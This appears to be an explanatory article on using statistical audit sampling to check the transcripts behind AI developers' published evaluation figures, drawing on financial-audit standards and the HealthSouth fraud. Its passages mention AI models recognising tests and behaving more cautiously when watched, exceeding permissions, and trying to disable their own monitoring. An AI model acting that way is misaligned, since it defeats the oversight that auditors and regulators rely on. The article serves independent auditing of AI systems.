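# Statistical Audit Sampling for Inspecting High-Volume AI Evaluation Records

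## What an inspector would check, and the basic arithmetic of sampling

Statistical audit sampling means examining a random sample of a large set of records to judge the whole set. Accountants use it to check invoices, manufacturers to check deliveries of parts, and election officials to check a count against the paper ballots. When rechecking every item behind a published total would take too long, an independent person rechecks a sample and calculates how likely it was to expose a serious error.

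AI developers publish totals of this sort about their own products. Before releasing a model, a company tests it on many thousands of tasks. Some measure ability, such as writing software or finding security flaws, and others measure conduct, such as whether the model refuses a dangerous request or keeps to the limits its user has set. The company then condenses the results into a few figures and publishes them in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. Customers and regulators see these figures, but the company usually keeps the underlying records to itself, and there are far more of them than an inspector could read even with full access.

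### From a transcript to a published figure

A *transcript* is the full record of one attempt by a model at one task. It includes the messages, the commands the model sent to outside tools and the results that came back. It also includes the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, if the developer records it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists monitoring of "full trajectories including chains of thought" among the company's precautions, where "trajectory" is another word for transcript. A *score* is the mark a transcript receives, such as pass or fail, flagged or unflagged, or a number of points out of ten. A person, a fixed program or a second language model may assign it. An *evaluation run* is one execution of a set of tasks on one version of a model, and it produces one transcript per attempt. A *summary claim* is the figure or conclusion the developer reports from these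 records.

In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for "higher-severity misaligned behavior" as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Misaligned behavior is conduct that departs from what the developer or user intended. If each model attempted each task once, the comparison summarizes more than 54,000 transcripts per model, each either flagged or not. A model's flag rate is the number of flagged transcripts divided by the number of tasks, but OpenAI reports the flagged counts here only as a ratio between the two models. An inspector would first want the counts themselves, because a fall from 400 flags to 200 and a fall from four to two are both halvings, and the second could easily be luck. If the counts were, for illustration, 400 and 200,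 Astra's flag rate would be 200 in 54,000, or 0.37%.

Some published figures are harder to check. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the same system card gave barely any detail about an internal hallucination benchmark, which tests how often the model makes things up, and left out the number of test items. Without that number, an inspector cannot tell whether an archive is complete or how many wrong answers a given percentage represents.

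### The ways a summary can be false

A *discrepancy* is a record that, when checked, doesn't support the way the summary claim counts it. The most obvious cause is a wrong score. In the Codex simulation, this would be a transcript in which Astra exceeded its permissions but wasn't flagged, or a harmless transcript that was. The two kinds of error can cancel out in the total, so a rate can be right even when many individual scores are wrong. An inspector would do better to count each kind separately.

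Someone can also alter or invent a transcript. For example, an engineer might delete the command that broke the rules, or a script might fill in plausible records for attempts that crashed. An inspector can spot a clumsy forgery by reading it, but a careful one looks just like a genuine record. To catch it, the inspector needs a separate record of the same event, such as the log of the server that received the model's commands.

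A sample drawn from the archive cannot reveal missing records, because an absent record has no chance of selection. Suppose the model made 54,200 attempts, 200 of them went badly, and somebody removed those 200 before the count. Every remaining transcript would be genuine and correctly scored, but the published rate would still be false. Whole runs can also go missing, as when a company runs an evaluation five times under different settings and reports only the most flattering result. Fortune describes re-running evaluations under different conditions to maximise scores as a known practice across the industry. It reports that some experts wondered whether this practice had a part in Astra's figures, though nobody in the article establishes that it did.

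A published claim can also misdescribe a correct count. Suppose a red team, a group that attacks a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, makes ten attempts at each task and succeeds in 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, at least one of the ten succeeds on about 18% of tasks, so a company that writes "attacks succeeded on 2% of tasks" has published a false claim even though its records are sound. Similar errors arise when a developer drops crashed attempts from the denominator without saying so, or compares two models that had different safeguards switched on. To find such errors, the inspector has to check the published sentence against the scoring instructions and the settings of the run, as well as the transcripts.

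### How many records to read

The inspector starts from a *frame*, the list of items from which to draw the sample, which here is an index of every transcript in the archive. The inspector, not the developer, should make the random draw. The developer should learn which entries were selected only after the archive is fixed, so that nobody can alter them beforehand. The arithmetic below holds only for a draw of this kind and doesn't apply to examples the developer has picked.

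Suppose that a share p of the archive consists of discrepancies. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − p. If the archive is large, each further draw has practically the same chance of missing, so the probability that n draws all miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ

and the *detection probability*, the chance that the sample contains at least one discrepancy, is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The inspector now has to choose two numbers. One is the *tolerable rate*, the largest share of discrepancies that would leave the summary claim acceptable. The other is the risk of seeing nothing even though the true rate stands at that limit; a risk of 5% corresponds to 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to the risk and taking logarithms of both sides gives

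n = ln(risk) / ln(1 − p)

which the inspector rounds up to the next whole record. The result is a *zero-finding sample*: if it turns up no discrepancy at all, the inspector can rule out, at the chosen confidence, a rate above the tolerable one.

At 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is ln(0.05), or −2.996. For a tolerable rate of 5%, the bottom is ln(0.95), or −0.0513. The result is 58.4, so the inspector reads 59 records. A tolerable rate of 1% requires 299 records, and a rate of 0.1% requires 2,995. At ten minutes a transcript, these three samples would take one reader about 10, 50 and 500 hours.

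For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so n is close to 2.996/p, which most people round to 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An inspector who has read n records and found no discrepancies can also use it to put an upper limit of about 3/n on the discrepancy rate. For 600 clean records, that limit is 0.5%. At 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

Nothing in the formula refers to the size of the archive. This surprises many people, who expect ten million records to need a far bigger sample than ten thousand. The exact calculation does take size into account. If the archive holds N records and D of them are discrepancies, the first draw misses with probability (N − D)/N, the second with probability (N − D − 1)/(N − 1), and so on, because the inspector does not put a record back after reading it. Multiplying n such terms and looking for the smallest n that brings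 the product down to 5% gives these sizes:

| Tolerable rate | Archive of 10,000 | Archive of 1 million | Archive of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| 1% | 294 | 299 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,588 | 2,990 | 2,994 |

The chance that a draw finds a bad record equals the share of bad records in the archive, and removing a few hundred good ones barely changes that share. In an archive of 10,000 records with 100 discrepancies, 298 clean draws leave 9,702 records and raise the share from 1% to 1.03%. In an archive of ten million with the same 1% rate, 298 clean draws change the percentage only in the fifth decimal place. Archive size begins to matter when the sample is a sizeable part of the archive, as in the bottom left cell of the table, where the inspector reads a quarter of the records.

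Random sampling works well for testing a rate but poorly for finding a few rare records. The required sample size stays the same as the archive grows only if the rate being tested also stays the same, and 1% of ten million is 100,000 records. An inspector may instead be looking for a fixed number of very serious transcripts, say 100 in which a model tried to disable its own monitoring. In an archive of ten million, that is a rate of 0.001%, and the inspector must read about 295,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If there is only one such transcript, the chance of finding it equals the fraction of the archive that the inspector reads, so 95% confidence means reading 95% of the archive.

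Choosing the tolerable rate therefore takes more thought than applying the formula. The lower the rate a developer claims, the more transcripts an inspector must read to confirm it. In the Codex example, the invented count of 200 flags leaves some 53,800 transcripts unflagged, some of which may deserve a flag. If the inspector sampled 299 of these and found no missed flags, that would rule out a missed-flag rate above 1%. But 1% of 53,800 is 538, so the true number of bad transcripts could still be nearly four times the 200 claimed. To rule out a doubling, the inspector would have to read about 800 unflagged transcripts and find no missed flags. Ruling out 20 missed flags, a tenth of the reported number, would take about 7,500.

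A sample with no discrepancies looks reassuring even when it is too small for its purpose. A sample of 300 records has a 95% chance of catching at least one discrepancy if 1% of records contain one, a 78% chance if 0.5% do, and only a 26% chance if 0.1% do. These figures assume the reader recognises every discrepancy in the sample. A reader who misses half of them needs roughly twice as many records for the same chance of catching one.

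The 95% figure means that if the true discrepancy rate were at the tolerable limit, about 95 in every 100 samples of this size would contain at least one discrepancy. It is not the probability that this particular archive is sound, which also depends on what the inspector had reason to believe beforehand. A test that requires a sample with no discrepancies can also fail to pass an archive that is within tolerance. If the true rate is 0.2%, well below a 1% limit, a sample of 299 records will contain at least one discrepancy about 45% of the time, and the inspector must then read more records before passing the archive.

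### Sound records and future behaviour

If the inspector reads 3,000 transcripts, finds nothing wrong, and has good reason to think the archive is complete, then the published figure describes what happened in the evaluation to within a small error. Reading the rest of the archive would not show whether the model will behave the same way when customers use it.

One reason for doubt is that a model may notice the test. In presenting its alignment results for Astra, OpenAI mentions limitations that come from evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being evaluated. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, which held the tasks constant and changed who the model believed it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and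 reasoned at greater length when they believed they were talking to employees of AI laboratories. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer ones. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, and its reasoning doesn't show this, a reader of the transcripts would find no discrepancy, because the score correctly records what the model did.

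The tested model may also differ from the one in use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of this problem, configuration drift, in which the weights stay the same but the developer changes the system prompt, relaxes a filter or connects a new tool, so the old result no longer applies. The paper also warns of portfolio blindness, in which an auditor examines the flagship product and misses a riskier internal model with wider permissions. An inspector checking for these problems starts from the deployed system.

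An obvious remedy would be to sample real use in the same way. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model when it does not think anyone is looking. Steinhardt was unconvinced about reviewing random interactions because, in his view, it does not let anyone anticipate new problems. A random sample of live traffic can estimate how often a known kind of failure occurs, without the artificiality of a test. It is of little use for predicting failures that have not yet happened, which is much of what safety evaluations are for.

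### Who would do the inspecting

On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight in the accord. The companies should run internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour; an internal team should check those controls; an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work; and a board committee should oversee the other three layers. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

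Officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December, and the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. None of the deadlines concerns access to evaluation records or sample size. An auditor could probably satisfy the accord by reviewing procedures and interviewing staff, without opening a transcript. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments or what independence requires,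 so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different degrees of rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection is fair.

Researchers outside the companies have asked for much more. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than a hundred signatories, calls for access equivalent to that of a company's own highly privileged employees, including the systems and data that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments. That seems to cover raw transcripts, but the letter is a request and gives inspectors no right to them. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. Sampling answers part of this complaint, since an auditor can use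 300 well-chosen documents to test a precise claim about a million. Staff interviews are still hard to replace for learning what the scoring rules meant or why someone restarted a run.

The closest proposal to sampling records is the scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues set out in January 2026. At AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks or months with one system, mostly through the interface that customers use, and takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, which lasts months or longer, the auditor receives "samples of training and testing logs" and records of how the company allocated its computing power, and reproduces some internal evaluations to verify that the company conducted them as described. At AAL-3, the auditor may examine any system, process or decision over several years. AAL-4 would add tamper-evident logs, inspections at short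 notice and several audit teams with no shared dependencies, to try to rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimated that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more. They judged AAL-4 not yet feasible and thought it might be ready in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

AAL-2 thus includes some raw records, but its description doesn't specify how large the samples of logs should be or who should draw them. Who draws them matters more. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors at this level assume that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. With a random draw from a complete frame, auditors would not need to assume representativeness, because they could use the formula to calculate the chance of an unrepresentative sample. They can't calculate that chance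 if the company chooses the logs. For the highest levels, Brundage and colleagues recommend random sampling of logs as one safeguard against selective disclosure, along with an accounting of computing power and protection for whistleblowers. They also recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. All of this remains a proposal, which binds a company only if a contract or a law adopts it.

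State law is beginning to move in that direction. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures that start work on audit standards and a registry of AI auditors, and a Virginia measure that orders a study of licensing. Illinois has gone furthest, with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requiring annual compliance audits by an independent third party from 1 January 2028. The requirement covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this as the first such mandate in the United States and notes that violating the Act carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million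 for later ones.

Under SB 315, the auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The audit clause does not name transcripts, but there is a good argument that it covers them. The same part of the Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The auditor must report on compliance with those duties, and can hardly judge a summary without some of the records behind it. A developer could still argue that policies and internal reports are all that is "reasonably necessary". The developer may also insist on review at its own premises and restrict note taking and copying, which would make it harder for an auditor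 to document a random draw so that someone else could repeat it.

The Illinois General Assembly set no rule on sample size, tolerable rates or confidence. The auditor's report must describe the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed, so a reader may learn whether the auditor sampled anything. The audit must also be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase from accountancy, where auditors have long had to decide how many records to check.

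## Financial auditing: sampling against a tolerable misstatement

Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its *AS 2315* covers sampling and first applied to audits of accounts for periods ending in mid-1983. Auditors in many other countries follow ISA 530, the international standard on sampling.

An auditor samples for two purposes. In a test of details, the auditor checks whether recorded amounts are right, for example by writing to customers to confirm what they owe. In a test of controls, the auditor checks whether staff followed a procedure, such as getting a manager's approval before each payment. An inspector of AI evaluation records could do both by rechecking scores and checking whether a second person reviewed each disputed score as the developer's policy required.

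### Planning the sample

The auditor starts with the objective, because it determines which list to sample from. A sample of recorded items, for instance, cannot reveal omitted ones. The auditor then sets the *tolerable misstatement*, the largest error in an account that, combined with errors elsewhere, would still leave the financial statements free of material misstatement. If the auditor samples only part of an account, the limit for that part should ordinarily be lower, since the rest may contain errors too. Similarly, an inspector who can open only two of the five evaluations behind a claim should set a lower limit for those two than for all five.

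The *risk of incorrect acceptance* is the risk that a sample supports a balance that is materially wrong, and the *risk of incorrect rejection* is the risk that it indicates a material error in a balance that is sound. Incorrect acceptance is more serious because the auditor stops looking for the error. The PCAOB treats incorrect rejection as a matter of efficiency, because the auditor will do more work and ordinarily discover the mistake.

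How much risk of incorrect acceptance an auditor can allow depends on the other evidence. The PCAOB offers a rough model:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the risk that a misstatement of the tolerable size remains undetected after the whole audit. IR, or inherent risk, is the risk that the account would contain such a misstatement if the company had no controls. CR is the risk that the company's controls miss it, and AP is the risk that the auditor's other checks, such as a comparison with last year's figures, miss it. TD is the risk of incorrect acceptance that the auditor can allow for the sample. Suppose the auditor wants AR at 5%, sets IR at 100%, and believes that the controls would miss half of such misstatements and the other checks would miss 30%. TD is then 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%. With a tolerable rate of 5%, a zero-finding sample needs 22 items at that risk, compared with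 59 at a risk of 5%.

An AI inspector would need evidence before taking such a discount. If nobody has tested the developer's own checks on its scores, the safe setting for CR is 100%. The safe setting for AP is also 100% if the inspector has no other way of testing the figure. With both at 100%, the sample alone has to bring the risk down to 5%.

The auditor examines every item that could by itself contain an error larger than the tolerable misstatement, and samples from the rest. In the Codex example, with its invented count of 200 flags, an inspector could read all 200 flagged transcripts and sample the 53,800 unflagged ones.

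Splitting the remaining items into groups of similar ones, known as stratification, can reduce the sample further. *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), gives the example of a fictional electrical supplier whose customers owe it $4.25 million on 1,100 accounts. The auditor can tolerate an error of $130,000. He examines all five accounts above $50,000, then divides a sample of 110 roughly in proportion to dollar value, taking 73 from the 250 other accounts of at least $3,000 and 37 from the 845 smaller ones.

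### Selecting, projecting and evaluating

Every item in the population should have an opportunity to be selected. The PCAOB accepts random methods, including systematic selection, in which the auditor takes items at a fixed interval, such as every hundredth item, from a random starting point. It also accepts haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items by hand without following any system.

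When the supporting documents for a sampled item are missing, the PCAOB ordinarily expects the auditor to count the item as a deviation in a test of controls. In a test of details, the auditor considers whether the conclusion would change if the item were misstated. If it would, the auditor must look for other evidence and consider what the missing documents imply about fraud and the integrity of management. The rule for tests of controls suits evaluation archives well, because without it a developer could hide discrepancies by claiming to have lost the files that contain them. If an inspector draws 299 transcripts and the developer can't produce one of them, the inspector should count it as a discrepancy, and the sample is no longer clean.

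The auditor then projects the errors in the sample onto the population. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor takes every twentieth item from a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements totaling $3,000 in the 50 items sampled. The sample is one twentieth of the population, so the projected overstatement is $3,000 / 0.05, or $60,000. This exceeds a tolerable misstatement of $50,000, even though the errors found total only $3,000. Similarly, three wrong scores in a sample of 50 transcripts project to 60 in an archive of 1,000.

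In a stratified sample, the auditor projects the misstatement in each group separately. Jones finds $6,300 of overstatement in the larger accounts he sampled, which hold 29.56% of their group's dollars, and $750 in the smaller ones, which hold 5% of theirs. Dividing each overstatement by its percentage gives projections of about $21,300 and $15,000. Adding the $1,000 of known error in the five largest accounts brings the total to $37,300, far enough below $130,000 for Jones to accept the balance.

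A projected misstatement just below the tolerable limit isn't sufficient, because the true misstatement could easily exceed the limit. For a $1 million balance with a tolerable misstatement of $50,000, the PCAOB regards a projection of $10,000 as reasonably safe. Its example for tests of controls uses a tolerable deviation rate of 5% and a sample of 60. Finding no deviations may support the control, but finding two or more may mean the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% is unacceptably high, even though two in 60 is only 3.3%. By the binomial formula, if the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer deviations about 42% of the time.

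The auditor also considers the cause of each misstatement, because fraud usually calls for a broader response than an unintentional mistake. Similarly, one doctored transcript should worry an inspector more than several transcripts that a grader misread.

These calculations cover only *sampling risk*, the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion because the auditor checked only some of the items. *Nonsampling risk* is the risk of error from any other cause, and it would remain even if the auditor checked every item. For example, the auditor may choose an unsuitable procedure or examine a false document without recognising it as false. The PCAOB defines nonsampling risk in paragraph .11, an amended version of which takes effect on 15 December 2026. According to the current text, good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. That seems optimistic for evaluation transcripts, where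 a reader may have to judge whether a long series of commands amounted to breaking a rule.

### Monetary unit sampling

In many accounts, a few large items make up most of the value. *Monetary unit sampling* addresses this by sampling individual dollars rather than invoices. The AICPA calls it probability-proportional-to-size sampling and mentions that some auditors picture each dollar as a hook that pulls up the whole invoice containing it.

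An account with a $1 million balance might have a tolerable misstatement of $50,000. If $50,000 of the recorded dollars are false, a random dollar has a 5% chance of being false, so the earlier formula applies with dollars in place of transcripts. Auditors use a shortcut called the reliability factor, which is 3.0 for a 5% risk and no errors (the 3 in the rule of three). They divide the tolerable misstatement by this factor to get a sampling interval of $16,667, then divide the balance by the interval to get 60 selections.

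To draw the sample, the auditor picks a random start between 1 and 16,667, say 9,000, and adds up the invoices in order. The invoice that contains the 9,000th dollar is the first selection, the one that contains the 25,667th dollar is the second, and so on. An invoice of $16,667 or more is certain to be selected. An invoice of $8,333 has a 50% chance, and one of $100 has a 0.6% chance.

If all 60 selections are correct, the auditor can conclude at 95% confidence that the balance isn't overstated by more than $50,000. If instead an invoice recorded at $2,000 should have been $1,500, it is overstated by 25% of its recorded value, a proportion auditors call the *tainting*. Each selection represents an interval of $16,667, so the projected error is 25% of that amount, or $4,167.

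The auditor also needs an upper limit on the total error. For a sample with no errors, the limit is 3.0 × $16,667 = $50,000. One error raises the reliability factor from 3.00 to 4.75, so the auditor multiplies the projected error by the difference, 1.75, and adds the result to the $50,000. The new limit is about $57,300, which is above the tolerable amount, so the sample fails because of a single $500 error.

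An auditor who expects some errors can allow for them at the start. The AICPA's method multiplies the expected error by 1.6 and subtracts the result from the tolerable misstatement. An expected error of $10,000 leaves $34,000, which reduces the interval to $11,333 and increases the sample to about 88. With these settings, the same 25% tainting gives an upper limit of about $39,000, so the auditor can accept the balance. Evaluation scores often involve some judgement, so an inspector should probably expect a few disagreements too and plan for the larger sample.

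### From dollars to transcripts

Most of the auditor's quantities have a direct counterpart in evaluation records:

| Financial audit | AI evaluation records |
|---|---|
| Account balance | Total of the scores behind a summary claim |
| Misstatement | Discrepancy |
| Tolerable misstatement of $50,000 | Largest number of wrong scores, or of wrongly awarded points, that leaves the claim acceptable |
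| Risk of incorrect acceptance | Chance of passing a false claim |
| Risk of incorrect rejection | Chance of challenging a sound claim |
| Items examined in full | All transcripts flagged as severe |
| Groups of similar items | Task types, model versions, flagged and unflagged transcripts |
| Tainting | Share of a transcript's points that it did not deserve |

The same figures also apply to graded transcripts. Suppose graders give each of 125,000 transcripts 0 to 10 points for safe conduct, for a total of 1 million points and an average of 8. If the inspector can tolerate 50,000 undeserved points, which would bring the true average down to 7.6, 60 selections are enough. A transcript that received 8 points and deserved 6 has a tainting of 25%, which projects to an overstatement of 4,167 points. Transcripts with zero points are never selected, but this doesn't matter here because a score of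 zero can't overstate safety.

Monetary unit sampling fails if the score measures harm. Tests of attacks on a model usually score a successful attack as 1 and a failed one as 0, and the developer reports the total as an attack success rate. A developer who wants a low rate would record successes as failures. Because the method selects items in proportion to their recorded value, a successful attack recorded as 0 has no chance of selection, however many items the inspector draws. The AICPA warns that the method is designed mainly to find overstatements, and that auditors must test zero balances separately if they matter to the audit.

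The simplest remedy is to reverse the score so that each failed attack counts as 1. The developer's incentive is then to overstate the total, and every record at risk of falsification has a positive value. Because these values are all equal, selection in proportion to value becomes an ordinary random sample of the recorded failures, and the zero-finding formula applies. An inspector who wants to concentrate on dangerous tasks can give each task a severity weight before the run and sample in proportion to that weight. The weight must not depend on the developer's recorded result.

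### Staying below the auditor's threshold

Examining only the large items works badly if the company knows the cutoff. In March 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued HealthSouth, then one of the country's largest healthcare providers. The SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* alleges that HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999 and had recorded fictitious assets to balance the books. According to the SEC, HealthSouth knew that its outside auditors questioned additions to a facility's fixed assets only above a certain dollar amount, so it kept the false additions below that amount. It also varied them between facilities, because equal increases would have looked suspicious.

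The agency repeats the allegation about the threshold in a second *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief*, against five members of the accounting staff. The false amounts in one employee's accounts sometimes came close to $80 million a quarter, and staff split them among many accounts. HealthSouth had about 1,800 facilities, so $80 million spread evenly across them would have been only about $44,000 each.

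The fraud is well established. *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth* (2004), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's record of an October 2003 hearing, reports that 15 former officers had pleaded guilty to federal charges that included conspiracy to make false statements to auditors. The company's forensic accountants put the fraudulent entries at about $3 billion. But the detail about the threshold comes from the SEC's allegations.

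A random sample would very probably have included some of the false entries. The SEC estimated that about a third of the property, plant and equipment that HealthSouth reported in mid-2002 did not exist. At that rate, ten dollars drawn at random from the account would have had less than a 2% chance of all being genuine.

The auditors would still have had to recognise that the entries they found were false. The SEC alleges that when they questioned one false addition, accounting staff altered a genuine invoice from another facility and gave it to them as support. A larger sample would not have reduced this nonsampling risk, but evidence from outside the company, such as a call to the supplier or a visit to see the asset, might have.

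Access to supporting documents also mattered. Kelly Cullison, then the company's compliance director, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that she had followed up an employee's complaint by searching the accounting system. She found large entries but could not tell whether they were legitimate, because she had no access to the supporting documents. An inspector with a list of scores and no transcripts would be in much the same position.

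An AI developer could use a known threshold in the same way. If inspectors read only transcripts with a severity score of 8 or more out of 10, the developer has a reason to adjust the grading instructions until serious cases score 7. Inspectors can still read every transcript at or above the threshold, provided they also draw a random sample from those below it.

### How firms choose sample sizes

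*Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the national offices of six international accounting firms, including the Big Four. For tests of controls, most of the firms reported confidence of 90% to 95%, tolerable deviation rates of 5% to 10%, and no expected deviations. Those settings produce samples of 22 to 59 items. For tests of details, confidence ranged from 30% to 96%, depending on how much other evidence the auditor had, and most samples contained 10 to 100 items. Audit teams may not always follow these national office policies.

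Samples of this size would be far too small for many AI safety claims. Finding no missed flags in 60 transcripts from the unflagged part of the Codex archive would still leave room for up to about 2,600 missed flags at 95% confidence. Auditors can work with 60 items only because they tolerate error rates of 5% or more and have other evidence.

Some of the firms' practices also weaken the assurance that a sample provides. Two firms said that a team may double a sample that has turned up a deviation, and accept the control if it finds no more. Suppose a team does this with 59 items at a time, and the true deviation rate is 5%. Each set has a 4.8% chance of being clean, so a team that always takes the second chance will wrongly accept the control about 9.5% of the time. Respondents also told Christensen and colleagues that teams sometimes fail to project a small error to the whole population,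 and the firms differed on whether a team may dismiss an error as a one-off. Caution is warranted because, according to the AICPA's guidance in *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* (2017), an error with an unusual cause may still be a sign of other unusual errors. A developer who attributes a bad transcript to a one-off glitch should therefore expect the inspector to count it as an error.

All six firms allow haphazard selection in tests of details, and five allow it in tests of controls. A more basic objection to this practice is that the sampling arithmetic holds only for random draws, so no one can calculate a confidence level for items that a person picked by feel. *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* largely concedes this, since it gives statistical samples a stated confidence but says only that the auditor expects nonstatistical ones to be representative.

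The PCAOB says that either statistical or nonstatistical sampling can provide sufficient evidence if the auditor applies it properly. It expects a nonstatistical sample ordinarily to be at least as large as a well-designed statistical one. The choice between them does not directly affect how carefully the auditor examines each item. Statistical sampling adds costs for training, design and selection, so the auditor may weigh cost against effectiveness.

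This is a reasonable answer for an auditor who has several other sources of evidence, but it doesn't meet the objection, because a larger sample doesn't correct a bias in how it was selected. The argument from cost has also weakened since 1983. Christensen and colleagues point out that spreadsheet software makes random selection straightforward, and cite evidence that auditors may struggle to choose unbiased samples by hand. An evaluation archive already has a digital index, so an inspector who picked transcripts haphazardly would save almost nothing and couldn't justify a confidence level.

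### Using predictions of error

Auditors increasingly have software that can help them by predicting which entries are wrong, but nobody knows how accurate it will be on a new company's books. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) propose a way to use the predictions without having to trust them. They adapted the term "risk-limiting" from election audits, which cap the chance of confirming a wrong outcome.

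Give each item i a weight πᵢ, its share of the total reported value, and let fᵢ be the fraction of its value that is misstated, between 0 and 1. The auditor wants to know m*, the misstated share of the whole:

m* = Σ πᵢ fᵢ

A *risk-limiting financial audit* produces an interval no wider than a chosen width ε that contains m* with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 5%, for example, the auditor might report with 95% confidence that between 2% and 7% of the value is misstated. The auditor checks items one at a time, updates the interval after each, and stops when its width is at most ε.

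The interval comes from a set of imaginary bets. For every possible value m of the misstated share, the auditor opens an account with $1 and bets before each draw that m is wrong. Findings count for more when the item was less likely to be selected. If m is the true value, the bets are fair, and the chance that the account ever reaches 1/δ dollars, or $20 for δ = 5%, is at most δ. If m is wrong, the account tends to grow quickly. The auditor crosses out every value whose account reaches $20, and the remaining values form the interval. The 5% limit covers the whole sequence of draws, so the auditor may look at the result after every item without raising the risk of crossing out the true value, which avoids the problem with doubling a failed sample.

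How the auditor uses the predictions depends on what is known about their accuracy. If every prediction is guaranteed to lie within, say, 10% of the true misstated fraction, the auditor can draw items in proportion to reported value times predicted misstated fraction, which concentrates the checking on items with large predicted misstatements. Without such a guarantee, Shekhar and colleagues have the auditor draw in proportion to reported value alone and use the predictions only to correct for chance variation in which items are drawn.

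The correction works because the predictions cover every item, including those the auditor never opens. If the sampled items have higher predictions than average, and the predictions have matched real errors so far, the sample probably overstates the total error, so the method lowers the estimate. The correction averages to zero over all possible draws, however bad the predictions are, so it can't bias the result. The method uses earlier draws to set the strength of the correction, and reduces it if the predictions are unrelated to the errors. If the predictions are poor, the auditor checks about as many items as they would without them, and the confidence statement still holds.

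Shekhar and colleagues tested the approach in simulations of small populations, with both ε and δ mostly at 5%. Sampling items in proportion to their value required noticeably fewer checks than sampling them with equal probability, especially when a few items held most of the value. Accurate predictions reduced the number further, whether they were used to guide the sampling or only for the correction. The correction helped more when predictions correlated more strongly with errors.

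The researchers also used records of house sales in King County, Washington, treating the prices as reported amounts. The dataset contained no known errors, so they made up errors for a tenth of the sales and trained a model to generate errors for the rest. Two simpler models then predicted the errors, with correlations of about 0.71 and 0.82. Sampling by value again beat equal-probability sampling by a wide margin, and the better predictor saved more checks. Predicting these errors was probably easier than predicting those in a real ledger, because another model had generated them. PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the Big Four accounting firms, funded the research.

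For evaluation archives, the guarantee is more useful than the test results because it holds for any set of errors. Every item in the simulations had at least a small misstatement, whereas an inspector may be looking for one wrong score in a thousand. A five-percentage-point interval would be too wide to check a flag rate of 0.37%, and the tests don't show how many checks a much narrower interval would take.

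Selecting transcripts in proportion to a model's suspicion scores would also be risky. If the model gives a bad transcript a score of zero, the inspector can never draw it, just like the successful attack recorded as zero. An inspector with an untested model should therefore give every transcript a known chance of selection that doesn't depend on the model, and use the model's scores only for the correction.

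## Acceptance sampling: deciding whether to pass a batch

An auditor uses a sample to estimate how wrong an account might be. A factory inspector usually only has to decide whether to accept a delivery of parts or send it back. Making that decision from a random sample is called *acceptance sampling*. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stresses that the main purpose is to decide whether a delivery is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality. A regulator who has to accept or refuse a developer's summary claim faces a similar decision.

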